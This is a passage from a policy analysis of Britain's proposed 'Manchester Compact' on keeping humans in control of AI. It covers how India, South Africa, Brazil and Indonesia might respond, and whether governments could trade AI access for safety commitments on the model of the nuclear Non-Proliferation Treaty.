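### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain's plan is much more direct. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that countries should agree to keep humans in control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for a Manchester Compact:

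- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit. Burnham hopes for agreement at the leaders' summit in November 2027 but has acknowledged that governments might need to act sooner, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

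The Compact only partly brings the two accounts together. Independent checks and openness about incidents would help countries worried about unfair welfare software as well as those worried about pathogens. But the four guardrails don't mention computing power, local languages, jobs, bias or the concentration of AI in a few companies. "A force for good" could include wider access but doesn't have to. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help train testers, although the stated purpose is the safety of frontier models.

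Britain has something to offer Brazil in particular. Burnham's UN speech in September included plans for a disinformation centre as well as the G20 push on AI (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Disinformation is not among the guardrails, but Britain could add it, at the risk of annoying the United States and Argentina.

In these first days, the four countries' earlier positions are a better guide to how they will respond than any formal reply:

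- **India** already accepts much of the language. At the G7 summit in June, Modi endorsed the Pope's emphasis on "meaningful human control", but he also put national sovereignty and inclusion among India's principles for AI, according to IANS's *PM Modi calls for human-centric AI and Global Cooperation at G7 Summit* (2026). Britain's AI minister arrived in India on 3 December. The Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026) describes company pilots and a student competition, but not the Compact.
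- **South Africa** may be the easiest of the four to persuade, since Ramaphosa signed the September call and Britain can give the country back its seat at the table.
- **Brazil and Indonesia** were missing from the early lists of signatories to both the September call and the Paris Call. Their G20 records suggest that they would ask for more on inequality and control over data.

The larger obstacles involve the United States and China. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both on board, but Trump has already shown a preference for light regulation and China for the UN. Britain presented itself in September as an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, but China may find that hard to accept because Britain is an American ally and coordinates the testing network.

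Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who chaired the 2009 summit that created the Financial Stability Board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, mentions the comparison along with divisions inside the British government and a tight timetable. In 2009 banks were failing in rich countries, and the G20 leaders all wanted the crisis to stop. The incidents of 2026 alarmed governments but did not cause losses on that scale. Britain is also asking others to accept principles before it has passed its own AI law. In November its government stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, a position close to what the United States got the G20 to accept at Chapel Hill.

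If consensus fails, Britain could issue a chair's statement or gather a smaller group of willing countries. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers increasingly see a need to work together. Such a group would move faster, but if its members were mostly rich, it would duplicate the testing network.

### Can governments trade access for safety?

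The idea of exchanging access to a technology for promises about its use comes from nuclear policy. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return they were to get help with peaceful nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament.

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe adapted this idea to AI in a 2024 proposal called "Chips for Peace". The United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and prevent states outside the group from undermining the arrangement. The group could withhold advanced chips as leverage. Another model is a shared laboratory. In *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024), Elliot Jones considers what a "CERN for AI", named after the European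 physics laboratory, might work on. Such a laboratory might let countries that could not afford frontier research alone take part in it under common safety rules.

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it objected to a lasting division between states that could have nuclear weapons and states that could not. It would probably dislike a similar division in AI. South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then gave them up before joining the treaty in 1991, may be more sympathetic. A shared laboratory like CERN would avoid that division, but CERN publishes its results. A laboratory studying dangerous AI models would have to keep some of its results secret, and its members would argue over who could see them.

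Both sides of the bargain also need something to offer. Indonesia can promise to report incidents, keep unregulated developers out of its data centres, protect any strong model it hosts, and admit only tested models to its market, though it has no frontier training run to pause. Its market of more than 280 million people makes the promise to admit only tested models valuable, especially if Brazil and India make it too. Macron's proposal to tie market access to the Paris principles relies on the same source of influence.

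The benefits these countries would get in return are less secure. When the United States cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models in June, Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, described a "major panic" among thinkers on AI outside the country. A government that had accepted inspections in exchange for access would have lost that access overnight. Copies of a model on secure machines in the region, or chips that the country already owns, would be a better return than an online account, but they would also be harder to take back from a government that broke its safety promises.

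Few governments with advanced AI are eager to share it. In a March report, Chatham House (2026) argues that the United States and China put national advantage before cooperation, while middle powers struggle to keep up. It calls coordination close to impossible under these conditions and recommends preparing for an AI crisis that might change them. Preparation also matters for the terms of access to AI, because the governments with the most advanced models would probably write the emergency rules within weeks of a disaster. Countries without a draft ready would find it hard to add a clause on computing power or local-language testing.
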